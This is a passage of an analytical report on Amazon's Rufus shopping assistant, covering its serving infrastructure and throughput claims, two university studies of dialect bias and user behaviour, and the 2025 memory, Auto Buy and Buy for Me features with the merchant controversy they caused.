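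This leaves out the time the machine needs to process Carla's question and the retrieved documents before it can write her first token. That processing can slow down Ben's answer. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) points out that how much a request is slowed depends heavily on which others share its batch. Continuous batching gives priority to processing new requests, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). This is usually the right choice for a chatbot, because a customer notices a blank screen more than a short pause in the middle of an answer.

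Researchers introduced continuous batching in 2022 in the Orca system, though Amazon Science later called it novel. By May 2026 it was the default in production systems, as *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) notes. Much of Amazon's work was making it run well on Amazon's chips.

Amazon's software sent each new request to the machine with the fewest unfinished requests, because assigning them in strict rotation works badly when one answer takes ten times as long as another. AWS reported five times the throughput of an earlier baseline. When traffic changed, engineers could also shift requests between regions, AWS's separate groups of data centers, in under 15 minutes.

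### What Amazon's figures add up to

According to AWS, Rufus ran on more than 80,000 Amazon-designed Trainium and Inferentia chips in three regions for Prime Day 2024. It served an average of 3 million tokens a minute and began responding to 99% of requests within a second. AWS also reported costs 4.5 times lower than with the other options it had evaluated, which it did not name, and 54% better performance per watt.

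Three million tokens a minute is only about 38 for each chip, or well under one a second. The rate is this low partly because Amazon split each copy of the model across several chips, using 24 processor cores on Inferentia machines or 32 on Trainium machines, with two cores per chip. A copy therefore occupied 12 or 16 chips and produced 7.5 to 10 tokens a second on average, which is still slow for a machine that could generate several answers at once.

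Some of the chips may not have been running Rufus. AWS (2024) wrote that Amazon deployed the 80,000 chips for services "such as Rufus and Search". Amazon also needed enough capacity for the busiest minutes, while the 3 million is an average. And if AWS counted only the tokens that the LLM generated, it left out the input tokens, which could number in the thousands when a question came with several product pages. Together, these explanations could easily account for the low number, but AWS did not give the peak or say how the chips were divided between services or how it counted tokens.

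The planner post's claim that Rufus handled "millions of queries per minute" is much harder to accept. At one million questions a minute, an output of 3 million tokens a minute would allow only three tokens per answer. Over 48 hours, that rate would total 2.9 billion questions, or 288 per person if ten million people used Rufus. Amazon put the total since launch at only "tens of millions" in an article it revised in September 2024.

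A short peak would not reconcile a million questions a minute with the average output, because answers of 200 tokens would require about 67 times that output. Counting every model call as a query would not be enough either. Kulkarni and colleagues put the number of calls per live question at one to five in the 2026 system. At five calls each, a million calls a minute would still mean 200,000 questions, and the average output would allow only 15 tokens per answer.

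The claim is probably a slip, because a few lines later the same post gives the load as "millions of tokens per minute", which agrees with the other account. It could still be true if Amazon also ran the planner on ordinary searches. AWS wrote that the planner handled keyword queries as well as conversational ones, and most searches would never have reached the LLM that wrote the answers. In that case, the 3 million tokens can't include the planner's output, since millions of plans a minute would alone reach that total.

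The lower figure fits the rest of the evidence. Three million tokens a minute for 48 hours comes to 8.6 billion, which is consistent with the "billions of tokens" mentioned in the planner post. If an answer averaged 200 tokens, that would be 43 million answers, a plausible number for several million customers.

Amazon kept using the 3 million figure after 2024. Roberts repeated it in his December 2025 talk, and Gopinath (2026), in *Amazon at MLSys*, presented it as a result for Prime Day 2025 with more than 120,000 chips, although AWS (2025) had counted just over 87,000 for that event. The average is unlikely to have stayed the same, because AWS reported that interactions with Rufus more than tripled in 2025. The figure is best treated as a 2024 measurement.

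### One model across several machines

By 2025 Amazon wanted to run a much larger LLM, one too large for a single machine's memory. That August, AWS explained how it had spread one copy across several machines. One machine, the leader, receives the requests, groups them into batches and sends the input to the others, the followers. All the machines run the model together and exchange intermediate results over a fast network. They divide up the text when processing the input, and the requests when generating the output.

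The machines often have to wait for one another's results, so even small network delays add up. To reduce these delays, Amazon grouped machines that were close together in the data center's network. It also had to treat each group as a single unit, because one faulty machine could stop the whole copy of the model. Monitoring software checked every machine and sent customers' requests elsewhere if one failed. Engineers updated one group at a time to keep the rest of Rufus running.

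AWS said Amazon ran the larger model for Prime Day traffic on "tens of thousands" of Trainium chips. Elsewhere in the post, it wrote "tens of thousands" of Trainium machines, but a full-size machine holds 16 chips, so that would mean at least 160,000 chips, far more than the 87,000 it had reported for the event. AWS also said the larger model made new shopping features possible and "significantly improved user engagement", but did not say how it had measured engagement or separated the model's effect from that of the new features.

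## Two university studies of Rufus in use

In 2025, university researchers published two studies of Rufus that were more systematic than the journalists' tests of 2024. A team at Cornell University put the same questions to Rufus in six varieties of English and counted the bad answers. A second team, mostly at American universities, recorded 40 people shopping with Rufus and then had AI programs imitate them. Both studies were small, but the researchers explained how they got their figures, which Amazon often did not do for its own.

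### The same questions in six kinds of English

Dialects differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation, and people sometimes write the way they speak. LLMs' training text probably contains much less of some dialects than of standard English, so they may handle those dialects worse. Earlier researchers mostly studied whether LLMs insulted or stereotyped dialect speakers. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, describes a 2024 test at the University of California, Berkeley, of dialects from places such as India, Ireland and Nigeria. ChatGPT's replies to these dialects were 25% worse for demeaning content than its replies to American or British English.

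Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, looked for harms that occur when a system does not work equally well for different people. A shopping chatbot can cause this kind of harm while being polite to everyone. If two customers ask whether a jacket is machine washable and only one gets the washing instructions, the other has received worse service.

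To test for this, the Cornell researchers needed questions that differed only in dialect. Existing collections were little help. One that earlier researchers had used paired tweets in African American English, which had little to do with shopping, with versions that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. The workers had also corrected the punctuation and sometimes removed the swear words, so an LLM that responded badly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing.

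Harvey and colleagues instead took 30 questions that Amazon had published as examples of what customers could ask or were already asking. Some were general, such as what to consider when buying headphones, and a few were about the customer's own orders. Six concerned a particular item: a pickleball paddle, a jacket, a cordless drill, a coffee maker, a mascara and a backpack. For each of these, the researchers picked a product at random from the first page of search results and asked Rufus the question on that product's page. Using Amazon's own examples probably made the test easier for Rufus, since a company is likely to check that its chatbot can answer the questions it publicizes.

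A program called Multi-VALUE then converted the questions into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. It uses fixed rules rather than an LLM, which tends to exaggerate a dialect when asked to imitate it. The rules come from a database in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 varieties of English. Multi-VALUE applies a dialect's obligatory features wherever the sentence allows, its rare features 30% of the time, and most features in between 60% of the time.

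Including the standard American original, each question now had six versions. Because few people type to a chatbot in perfect prose, the researchers then made each version less formal in three stages. They put everything in lower case, then removed the punctuation, then added typos, such as a doubled letter or a letter from a neighboring key. Thirty questions in six varieties at four levels of formality came to 720 prompts.

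The researchers entered all 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's mobile app, using a new account and clearing the chat history after each one. They entered each prompt only once because Rufus had consistently given the same response when they repeated a prompt.

They marked a response as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it could not access some information, and as incorrect if it was factually wrong. For example, when a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "olde TVs", Rufus said these were known for their vintage look. For questions about a particular product, a response counted as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page. This test was fairly lenient because that text could itself be wrong.

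### Which dialects Rufus handled worse

Harvey and colleagues chart the rates for each dialect without giving the numbers, but they report which differences from standard American English were statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance.

| Dialect | Rufus more often unsure | Rufus more often incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | No significant difference | Yes |
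| Indian English | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean English | Yes | Yes |
| Appalachian English | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Chicano English | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Rufus gave the most unsure and incorrect responses when a prompt was in one of the five dialects and also contained typos. It understood misspelled questions more easily when the grammar was standard. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. When the researchers compared only the prompts with typos, only Singaporean English had significantly more incorrect responses than standard English. There were 30 such prompts per dialect, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in the others.

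Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", and this omission, which linguists call the zero copula, caused a large share of the errors. On the jacket's product page, the researchers typed "is this jacket machine washable?" and Rufus replied with the fabric and the care instructions. When they typed the African American English version, "this here jacket machine washable?", Rufus replied with links to other jackets.

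The same thing happened with other products. Rufus got 6 of 108 questions about a particular item wrong (6%) when they included the verb, and 25 of 36 wrong (69%) when they didn't. In all 25 cases, it searched for other products instead of answering.

Rufus probably mistook these questions for searches. Without "is", the sentence looks like "jacket machine washable", which a customer might type to find a new jacket. If the query planner chose a product search, the LLM that wrote the answer may never have received the care instructions. The customer was already on a jacket's page, which should have been a strong hint that they meant that jacket.

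If this explanation is right, the problem should have been fairly easy to fix, because Amazon could have trained the planner on questions without the verb and left the main LLM unchanged. Harvey and colleagues did not blame the planner specifically, but they too thought Rufus could serve people who write in these dialects dramatically better if Amazon trained it to handle common patterns like this one.

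Rufus was also significantly worse at Indian English, in which the missing verb is not common, so the missing verb can't explain all of the results. The researchers did not identify another feature that would explain the Indian English result.

### The same feature in other language models

Koenecke also co-wrote a follow-up, *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, October 2025), which used Multi-VALUE to convert thousands of test questions into dialect and put them to three general LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It found that three features did particular harm, namely the zero copula, "y'all", and "it" in place of "there", as in "it's a store on the corner". On the questions where it could occur, each feature alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy that the models lost in dialect.

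The total loss was small, however. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-4o-mini answered 87.7% correctly in standard English and 85.8% in African American English. Accuracy on this test fell most with Singaporean English, by 3 to 6 percentage points across the three models.

Pan and colleagues emphasize larger losses, of up to about 20 points, but they counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. That method exaggerates the loss when a model is partly guessing. The smallest model, Gemma 2B, got 34.1% of a difficult set right in both standard English and Singaporean English. By their method it lost more than 21 points, because they counted the questions it got right only in standard English and excluded those it got right only in Singaporean English.

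Rufus did far worse than any of these models when the verb was missing, which is consistent with the planner being at fault. A model taking a multiple-choice test is given a question and only has to pick an option, whereas Rufus first had to identify the customer's message as a question.

Chatbots also serve some other groups of users worse. MIT News reported in February 2026 that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all older models by then, were sometimes less accurate for people with lower English proficiency or less formal education, and refused to answer them more often.

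### How much the audit can show

Each question appeared at four levels of formality, so the 36 prompts without the verb were probably only nine different sentences, covering about six products at most. Some of these sentences also had other changes. "This here jacket", for example, has an extra word as well as a missing one, and the extra word may have contributed to the errors. The difference between error rates of 69% and 6% is still hard to dismiss, but another set of products could have given a noticeably different figure.

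It is also uncertain how closely the prompts resemble what people type. Multi-VALUE mostly changes grammar and leaves vocabulary alone, and someone who says "this here jacket" to a friend may not write it to a shopping app. The audit could therefore overstate Rufus's problems with dialect. But Pan and colleagues cite research in which LLMs did even worse with African American English written by people than with Multi-VALUE's imitation of it, so the audit could equally understate them. Harvey and colleagues present their results as evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, and say that only prompts written by people could show bias against the speakers.

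The study also did not test the dialects equally. The linguists' database lists 76 features that are at least occasionally used in Appalachian English, but only 32 for Chicano English. As a result, many of the Chicano prompts came out identical to the standard ones, and Rufus gave the same answers. The lack of a significant difference for Chicano English is therefore weak evidence of how Rufus served people who write in it. The program changed some of the Appalachian prompts so much that their meaning suffered, and the researchers had to replace them.

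Rufus did worse with Singaporean English than with standard English on every test, including the one with typos, but Singaporean English was the only one of the five dialects for which native speakers had not checked Multi-VALUE's output. Part of the gap may be due to sentences that no Singaporean would write.

Harvey and colleagues also audited a copy of Rufus, because typing 720 questions into a phone is slow. They made the copy by giving GPT-4o-mini a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, though they could not verify that the instructions were real. The copy had no access to Amazon's products, so they could only record whether its answers expressed uncertainty. It agreed with the real Rufus on more than 90% of identical prompts, and its answers also expressed uncertainty more often when the prompts were in dialect.

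The agreement is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. If Rufus and the copy each gave unsure answers to 5% of prompts, at random, they would still agree on about 90%, because both would usually give a sure answer. The copy's results suggest that GPT-4o-mini had a similar weakness, but they aren't good evidence about Rufus.

The audit describes Rufus as it was by mid-2025, when it was still in beta. By that November, Amazon was sending questions to several models, which may have fixed the problem, left it unchanged or introduced new ones. Burke wrote about the audit for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle at the end of December 2025, quoting Harvey, who called consistent dialect bias of this kind "impactful and alarming". The article contains no reply from Amazon and no mention of a later test of Rufus. Burke also wrote that Rufus gave vague or incorrect answers to people writing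 in African American English, but no such people took part in the audit, and only incorrect answers were significantly more common for that dialect.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit. It would not have been difficult, since the researchers released their questions and the code for converting them. Typing the jacket question both ways would have taken a minute and shown whether the most obvious fault remained.

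### Forty people shopping with Rufus

The Cornell audit measured Rufus's answers without involving customers. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (September 2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues observed people using Rufus to shop. They recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific, which finds paid research participants, and 40 finished the study. Participants were aged 21 to 59.

Each person shopped for two things, which made 80 sessions. One group looked for the highest-resolution monitor they could get for up to $400 and an outfit for a summer wedding with a green theme. The other looked for an ergonomic chair for up to $800 and a waterproof hiking jacket. The clothing budget was $200 in both groups. The researchers told everyone to use Rufus and put the chosen item in their cart, but nobody had to pay for it.

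A browser extension recorded what participants typed and clicked in the chat and in the rest of the store. When they clicked on a product that Rufus had recommended, a pop-up prompted them to explain why. Participants filled in a long survey about themselves before shopping and rated the experience afterwards.

Most of them sent Rufus only one or two messages per session, and the average was 1.9. The first message was about 15 words long and usually included the type of product and the budget. Those who sent a second typically added a requirement or asked for alternatives. People sent slightly more messages about clothes (2.1) than about monitors and chairs (1.8), perhaps because a suitable wedding outfit is harder to describe than a monitor.

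Rufus users did much of their shopping outside the chat. A session lasted about six minutes and included nearly 12 clicks, only about one of them on a product Rufus had recommended. People also typed something almost five times per session but sent fewer than half as many messages to Rufus, so some were probably using the ordinary search bar too.

The participants almost never tapped the follow-up questions that Rufus suggested. They averaged 0.13 taps per session, or about ten taps across all 80 sessions, and the counts vary so much that one or two sessions probably account for most of the taps. Amazon's researchers had put a good deal of work into writing such questions. The study may understate their appeal, because each tap opened the window asking for a reason, which could soon become annoying. The participants had also been told exactly what to buy, so they had less need of suggestions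 than someone who is just browsing.

### What they thought of it

Every participant found something to put in the cart, and they rated their satisfaction with their choices at an average of 4.5 out of 5. They would probably all have found something without Rufus, because Amazon sells a vast number of monitors and jackets and they could browse as well as chat. The study had no group that shopped using only the search bar, so it can't show whether Rufus helped people choose better or faster. Participants were also rating products, such as a chair, that they had seen only in pictures and would never use.

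The comments are more informative. Several participants praised Rufus for quickly finding products that matched their request, and one compared it to "having a personal shopper". This was easiest when they already knew what they wanted. Software can check a request for a high-resolution monitor under $400, for example, against a product's specifications.

The complaints were often about clothes. One participant was frustrated that Rufus wrongly assumed they were a man and showed men's clothing first. Another, looking for the green wedding outfit, complained that Rufus had taken them for a woman. A single question would have prevented both mistakes, and Amazon had said in December 2024 that it had programmed Rufus to ask clarifying questions.

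People also disliked seeing so few products at once. Ordinary search results show dozens of items to scan and compare, while Rufus showed a handful. Some participants said they would use Rufus to begin a search, which fits how most of them behaved. Others would use it only if its recommendations became more transparent and better tailored to their situation. Some worried that shopping assistants might manipulate them.

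A study of 40 people can reveal common annoyances but is too small to show how common they are among Amazon's customers. All but one participant gave English as their language, and the researchers did not compare groups of participants, so the study can't show whether dialect speakers had the trouble one would expect from the Cornell audit.

The study may also be less independent of Amazon than it looks. Four of its ten authors are listed as independent researchers, with no employer named. Sun and colleagues cite a paper on conversational shopping at Amazon whose lead author has the same name as one of the four, Chen Luo. But the study reports many complaints about Rufus, so there is no sign that the team tried to flatter it.

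### Replacing the shoppers with programs

The study's main purpose was to find out whether software could stand in for the participants. Companies change their chatbots every few weeks, and recruiting people to test each version is slow and expensive. Sun and colleagues therefore used an LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to imitate each participant. They gave it a description of the person, based on the survey and on how that person had shopped, and set it the same two tasks.

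The LLM received a simplified text version of each page and chose the next action, such as clicking on a product or typing a question to Rufus. Other software carried out the action in a browser and returned the new page. Researchers call a program that works this way an LLM agent. After each task, the agent filled in the same questionnaire as the person it was imitating.

In some ways the agents matched people well. They sent 2.1 messages per session, close to the 1.9 that people sent, and they put a product in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. The researchers scored the agreement between people and agents on whether to buy at 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But according to the study, every person had chosen something to buy, so a program that always put an item in the cart, regardless of which item, would have scored 1.

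The agents rarely chose the same product as the people they were imitating. The paper gives the share of matching pairs as 1.3% in one place and about 2% in another. There was probably only one match, since one in 80 sessions is 1.25%.

This doesn't necessarily mean the agents chose badly. One participant picked a 27-inch LG monitor and the matching agent picked one from MSI with the same resolution, and the participant might have been happy with either. People don't always repeat their own choices, and the researchers did not ask anyone to do the same task twice to measure this. More worryingly, 45% of the agents' selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of the people's. A retailer that used agents to predict demand would overestimate sales of a few popular items and miss some of the variety in what customers want.

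The agents also reached their choices differently. They clicked on more of the recommended products than the 40 participants did (1.9 per session, against 1.2) and tapped six times as many of Rufus's suggested questions. If Amazon had relied on these agents to test the suggested questions, it would have greatly overestimated how appealing shoppers found the questions.

The agents' average ratings did not differ significantly from the people's on most survey questions, including those on helpfulness and trust. The agents gave lower ratings than the people did for satisfaction with the products they had chosen, averaging 3.97 out of 5. The paper contradicts itself on whether agents or people reported a stronger preference for Rufus over ordinary search, so that comparison is unusable.

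The agents' comments were much less useful than their average ratings, which looked about right. The agents praised Rufus for being efficient and well organized, and hardly ever mentioned a frustration. None complained, as people had, about seeing too few products at once. A designer who read only the agents' reports would have missed the problems most worth fixing.

Sun and colleagues recommend using agents for quick early tests and people for the judgments that matter, which seems sensible. Agents can check after every update that a shopper can still get from a question to a full cart. Tests without people also work well when there is a clear standard for a good answer. The Cornell researchers could tell that Rufus had failed on the jacket question without asking any customers, because the care instructions were on the page and Rufus had not given them. A company still has to ask its customers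 whether a wedding outfit is attractive or a list of five jackets is too short, because there is no such standard for those questions.

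## November 2025: from answering questions to buying

In 2024, Rufus could recommend a pair of headphones, but customers had to watch the price and place the order themselves. After Amazon's November 2025 upgrades, Rufus could also remember facts about a customer, fill a cart on request, and buy an item once its price fell far enough. Price history had already been available since 2024, and Buy for Me, which lets customers have Amazon buy items from other retailers' websites, since April 2025. Mistakes also became more serious, because customers have to cancel or return a bad purchase instead of just ignoring a bad recommendation.

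### What Rufus remembered

Rufus's new account memory drew on what customers had browsed, bought and said about themselves. In Amazon's example, a customer had mentioned sons aged 5 and 8 who loved sports, a golden retriever that shed, and a preference for organic produce. If that customer asked about a Roomba robotic vacuum, Rufus would point out that the vacuum picks up pet hair. Amazon also planned to include activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible, its services for books, video and audiobooks.

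An LLM doesn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so other software has to store such details and add the relevant ones to the LLM's input. The dog is relevant to a question about vacuum cleaners but not headphones. Amazon did not explain how it chose which details to add.

Customers could ask Rufus what it remembered about them, and could add or correct details in the chat. The shoppers in Sun and colleagues' study whose sex Rufus had guessed wrong could have used this to fix the mistake permanently. But if the memory stored a wrong guess, a customer who never asked about it might keep being shown the wrong clothes without knowing why. Correct details, such as a child's age, also go out of date.

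PPC Land's *Amazon Rufus 'Tell us about you' ties search results* (2026) describes a free-text box that Amazon was adding to Rufus in April 2026 for customers to describe their style, hobbies, family or pets. Vanessa Hung, a consultant to online sellers, expected two people searching for "storage bins" to see different products if one had mentioned three children and the other a minimalist home office. Her prediction is plausible, because Amazon had said in November that memory affected search results, but she based it on her reading of the feature, not on a test.

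Amazon later had a page called About You, where customers could view and edit their details and remove any they didn't want it to use for personalization. Removing a detail didn't necessarily delete it. When the box appeared, PPC Land noted that Amazon had not documented how long it kept the profiles or whether it also used them to target advertising elsewhere.

Memory also let customers reorder things in plain language. One of Amazon's examples was "Reorder everything we used to make pumpkin pie last week." An order history doesn't show which purchases went into a pie, so Rufus had to infer that from the items. It could easily miss flour bought months earlier, or reorder a jar of cinnamon that was still nearly full. But Rufus only put the items in the cart, with alternatives for any that were unavailable, so the customer could check them and fix a mistake in a few seconds before paying.

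### Several models and a set of tools

In 2024, a query planner decided what to fetch and Amazon's own shopping LLM wrote the answer. AWS explained in November 2025 that Amazon no longer relied on that LLM alone because the Rufus team wanted to handle harder requests, which needed better reasoning, several steps, and the ability to process more text at once. Retraining its own model was also slow, and other developers kept releasing more capable ones.

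The team turned to Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that gives customers access to models from several developers. This let them try a new model with few changes to the rest of Rufus, and Bedrock ran the machines, including in new countries. AWS said that development became more than six times faster, but did not say what it had timed. Its post is also an advertisement that ends by encouraging readers to try Bedrock. The reasons it gives for using Bedrock are still believable, because outside models had improved a great deal since Amazon rejected them before the 2024 launch. Amazon also kept using its own LLM.

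A router now chose among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova models and the custom LLM for each question, based on their ability, speed and answer quality. A smaller, faster model could handle "what is the wattage on this drill?", while planning a camping trip required longer reasoning and a web search. Using the stronger model for the drill question would waste a little time and money, a less serious mistake than risking a poor camping plan by using the weaker one. Amazon did not publish which model received which questions or how often the router chose badly.

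Rufus had two ways to give the chosen model the information it needed. If a customer was clearly asking about past orders, other software included the order history in the model's first input. The model could then answer in a single call, with no risk that it would fail to look up the orders or look up the wrong ones. This only works when the software can determine in advance what information the model will need.

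The model could also call a tool. If a customer asked whether an item had been on sale in the past 30 days, the model wrote a short structured request for the item's price history. Other software ran the request and returned the prices, and the model then either answered or called another tool. Joshi and colleagues had designed their planner to avoid this slow back-and-forth. Amazon reduced the delay by running several tool calls at once and by using prompt caching, which means a model doesn't have to process the same opening text again for every request.

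A model can use tools to take actions as well as to look up information such as a price. Rufus became agentic through tools that can add an item to the cart or set up a purchase.

Rufus could also search the web using Nova Web Grounding, a tool that finds and cites web pages. AWS reported that it "significantly reduced answer defects" but gave no figures. Amazon's list of sources included The New York Times, USA Today, Good Housekeeping and Vogue. These sources should help most with the broad questions that Rufus had answered badly in 2024, such as which winter gloves are best, because a magazine's tester may have compared ten pairs.

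### One Auto Buy order

To set a sensible target price, a customer needs to know what the item usually costs. Rufus could show an item's price over the past 30 or 90 days, a clear improvement on the summer of 2024, when it could not tell Marketplace Pulse whether an item had been cheaper on Prime Day. More than 50 million customers had used price history by May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's Rufus now shows a full year of price history*. Ninety days was rather short for judging a Black Friday deal, because it went back only to late August and so missed the previous Black Friday. Amazon extended the history to a year in May 2026.

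Customers could also set a price alert through Rufus. The product page had no button for this, according to *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, a December 2025 guide from ConsumerAffairs, so customers had to open Rufus in the app and type or say "Set price alert". Rufus replied with the current price and the lowest of the past 30 days, and asked for a target price. Members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription, could then tick a box for Auto Buy, and Amazon would order the item at that price instead of only sending a notification.

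Suppose a Prime member is looking at headphones that cost $100 and types "buy these headphones when they're 30% off". AWS's account and a test in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* suggest roughly these steps:

1. The LLM recognizes a request for an automatic purchase, identifies the headphones from the open product page, and turns "30% off" into a target of $70.
2. Rufus shows the details, and the customer ticks the Auto Buy box to confirm them.
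3. The LLM calls a tool that creates a record in Amazon's price alert and Auto Buy service. The record must identify the customer, the exact item and the target price. It stays active for six months unless the customer cancels it.
4. Ordinary software compares the current price with $70 every 30 minutes. The LLM takes no part in this.
5. Some weeks later the price drops to $68. At the next check, the software orders one pair, using the customer's default card and default address.
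6. Amazon notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel for free.

AWS wrote that "traditional software" managed the record and acted on it. AWS did not say why, but an LLM is useful in the first step because people phrase their requests in many ways. After that, the system only has to compare two numbers, which ordinary software does with very little computation and the same result every time.

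Checking a price every 30 minutes for six months adds up to nearly 9,000 checks. If an LLM did the checking and misread the price only once in 10,000 times, it would still more likely than not make at least one mistake before the request expired.

### What could still go wrong

The software buys whatever the record specifies, so most of the remaining risk lies in how the customer and the LLM set up the record. If the headphones have a list price of $130, "30% off" could mean $91, which is 30% off the list price, or $70, which is 30% off today's price. Each alert also covers only one version of a product, so a customer who has the wrong color open will get the wrong color. The customer can catch both mistakes by reading the confirmation box.

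An automatic order may also go to an old default address. Modern Retail imagined a shopper who had put garden tools on watch, forgotten about them, and no longer wanted them when the order went through months later. The 24-hour cancellation window is a good safeguard, but only for customers who see the notification. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's Black Friday 2025* (2025) also warned parents that children with access to the app might trigger purchases.

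Auto Buy could also miss a short deal, because it checked prices only every 30 minutes. Amazon's *It's the Season for Savings* (2025), the press release that disclosed the feature, promised that shoppers would "never miss limited-time holiday discounts".

*Amazon* (Cobalt_Blue_FF, 2026), a post on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals, listed further limits. Auto Buy covered only items that Amazon stored and shipped itself, and only one unit of each. A customer could have up to 200 requests at a time. Coupons and promotional discounts did not apply, so a shopper who ordered by hand with a coupon might pay less than one who used Auto Buy.

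Several people who replied to the post suspected that Amazon would use the requests to learn how much each customer was willing to pay. They had no evidence of this, though a target price is a fairly direct sign of what a customer will pay. Another commenter expected Auto Buy to cost Amazon money, because customers who had set a target would no longer buy on impulse when the price came close to it.

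It is unclear how many customers used Auto Buy. Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that he wasn't sure many would discover it, since they had to know to ask Rufus for it.

### A saving of 20%, compared with what?

Amazon said that Auto Buy customers were saving an average of 20% per purchase. Neither its announcement nor AWS's post specified the price used for comparison, which greatly affects the size of the reported saving.

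| Compared with | Price | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The list price | $130 | 38% |
| The price when the customer made the request | $100 | 20% |
| The usual price over the past 90 days | $85 | 6% |

The price at the time of the request is perhaps the most natural baseline, because Amazon's software would have both prices. But the average saving would then largely reflect what customers asked for, because a customer who asks for 20% off will either save at least 20% or buy nothing.

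An average "per purchase" also leaves out requests that never led to a purchase. If ten customers each ask for 20% off headphones and the price falls far enough for only two of them, the average saving is still at least 20%. The other eight either have no headphones or gave up and paid full price. Amazon did not say what share of requests ended in an order.

EcomCrew's *Amazon's Rufus Can Now Buy Things for You* pointed out that the 20% figure also shows who used the feature, namely bargain hunters willing to wait. Many of them might have caught the same sale without Rufus by watching the price themselves. Amazon published the figure in the same month it disclosed Auto Buy, so it describes only the earliest users. A customer who sets a target of 20% off and gets it pays less than on the day of the request, but the figure can't show how much less people spent because of Auto Buy.

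### Buying from other retailers

Auto Buy works only within Amazon's store, while Buy for Me, which Amazon began testing in the US in April 2025, covers products that Amazon doesn't sell. A customer who searched for a brand might see some of its products in a separate section of the results. After tapping "Buy for Me", the customer confirmed the address, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. Amazon's software then filled in the checkout form on the brand's website with the customer's name, address and payment details. The brand delivered the item and handled any return.

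The customer approved each Buy for Me purchase individually, so a forgotten request could not lead to one. But AI models played a larger part in the purchase. Amazon used Nova and Claude to complete it, probably because every retailer's checkout is different and a fixed program would need constant repairs.

By November 2025 Rufus was also suggesting products from other retailers. Some of these products had a Buy for Me button, and others had a Shop Direct button, which sent the customer to the retailer's website. Amazon said Buy for Me had grown from 65,000 products at launch to more than half a million.

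Some of the retailers did not know their products were listed on Amazon. Angie Chua, who runs the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in California and had always avoided selling on Amazon, noticed strange orders in late December from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". After she posted a video about them on 28 December, other shop owners searched for their own brands. Amanda Stewart of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing company in Utah, found her catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026).

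Many of the complaints were about consent, but the listings also contained errors. Chua received orders for products that were out of stock or discontinued, and one of her vinyl stickers appeared with a photo of pants. The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a customer who expected a softball-sized stress ball from Sarah Burzio's shop in Virginia, which sold only a smaller one. Burzio had been pleased with the extra orders until customers began demanding refunds from her for Amazon's mistake.

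The artist Sammy Gorin found a more serious fault when she used Buy for Me to buy one of her own wholesale products. She sold these to other shops through a password-protected part of her website, where buyers had to prove that they were exempt from sales tax. If ordinary shoppers could buy them through Buy for Me too, she might owe tax on the sales, and her retail customers would learn her wholesale prices. Some of the brands that Stewart stocked did not allow their products on Amazon, and one contacted her to ask why they were there.

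Chua set up a survey for affected businesses, and 187 had filled it in by the time of the Bloomberg report. The respondents had volunteered after hearing about the problem, so the survey can't show what share of the retailers in Buy for Me had been included without knowing it.

Amazon replied that Buy for Me and Shop Direct were tests that helped customers find products and brought businesses new sales, and that feedback had been positive. It said any business could opt out by email and Amazon would remove its products promptly. This seems to have been broadly true. Karla Hackman, a jewelry artist in New Mexico, wrote to Amazon on a Saturday and her pieces were gone by Tuesday, although Chua found jumbled remnants of her listings after Amazon said it had removed them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amazon took no commission on the purchases. Engadget's *Amazon's 'Buy for Me' AI will purchase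 stuff from third-party websites* reported that, at the launch, Amazon had not said whether it would take one later.

Amazon's spokesperson did not say why the company had enrolled sellers without telling them. In April 2025 Amazon had written that brands "have the choice if they want to participate", but brands couldn't make that choice if they didn't know they were enrolled. According to GeekWire, Amazon's system was also supposed to check a brand's website for an item's price and whether it was in stock, but Chua's canceled orders show that this sometimes failed.

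Retailers also pointed to Amazon's treatment of other companies' shopping agents. In November 2025 Amazon had sued Perplexity to stop its AI browser from making purchases in Amazon's store. Amazon said that outside agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Buy for Me operated fairly openly, since its orders came from recognizable addresses. But it respected a retailer's decision only after the retailer found out and objected, which was much less than Amazon demanded of Perplexity.

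In March 2026 Amazon gave retailers a proper way to join, by letting them send product details, prices and stock levels through services that many of them already used. This should prevent most orders for sold-out items, at least for retailers that sign up. PPC Land's *Amazon opens Shop Direct to third-party feeds* contrasted this opt-in model with the January controversy. But Amazon also said in its announcement that tens of millions of products were already available through Buy for Me, at least 20 times the figure it had given in January. The new connections had only just opened, so they can't explain that growth. Amazon was also still telling other retailers how to opt out.

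## Advertising in Rufus's answers

Sponsored listings in search results bring in most of Amazon's advertising revenue, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported $17.2 billion in advertising revenue for the first quarter of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier.

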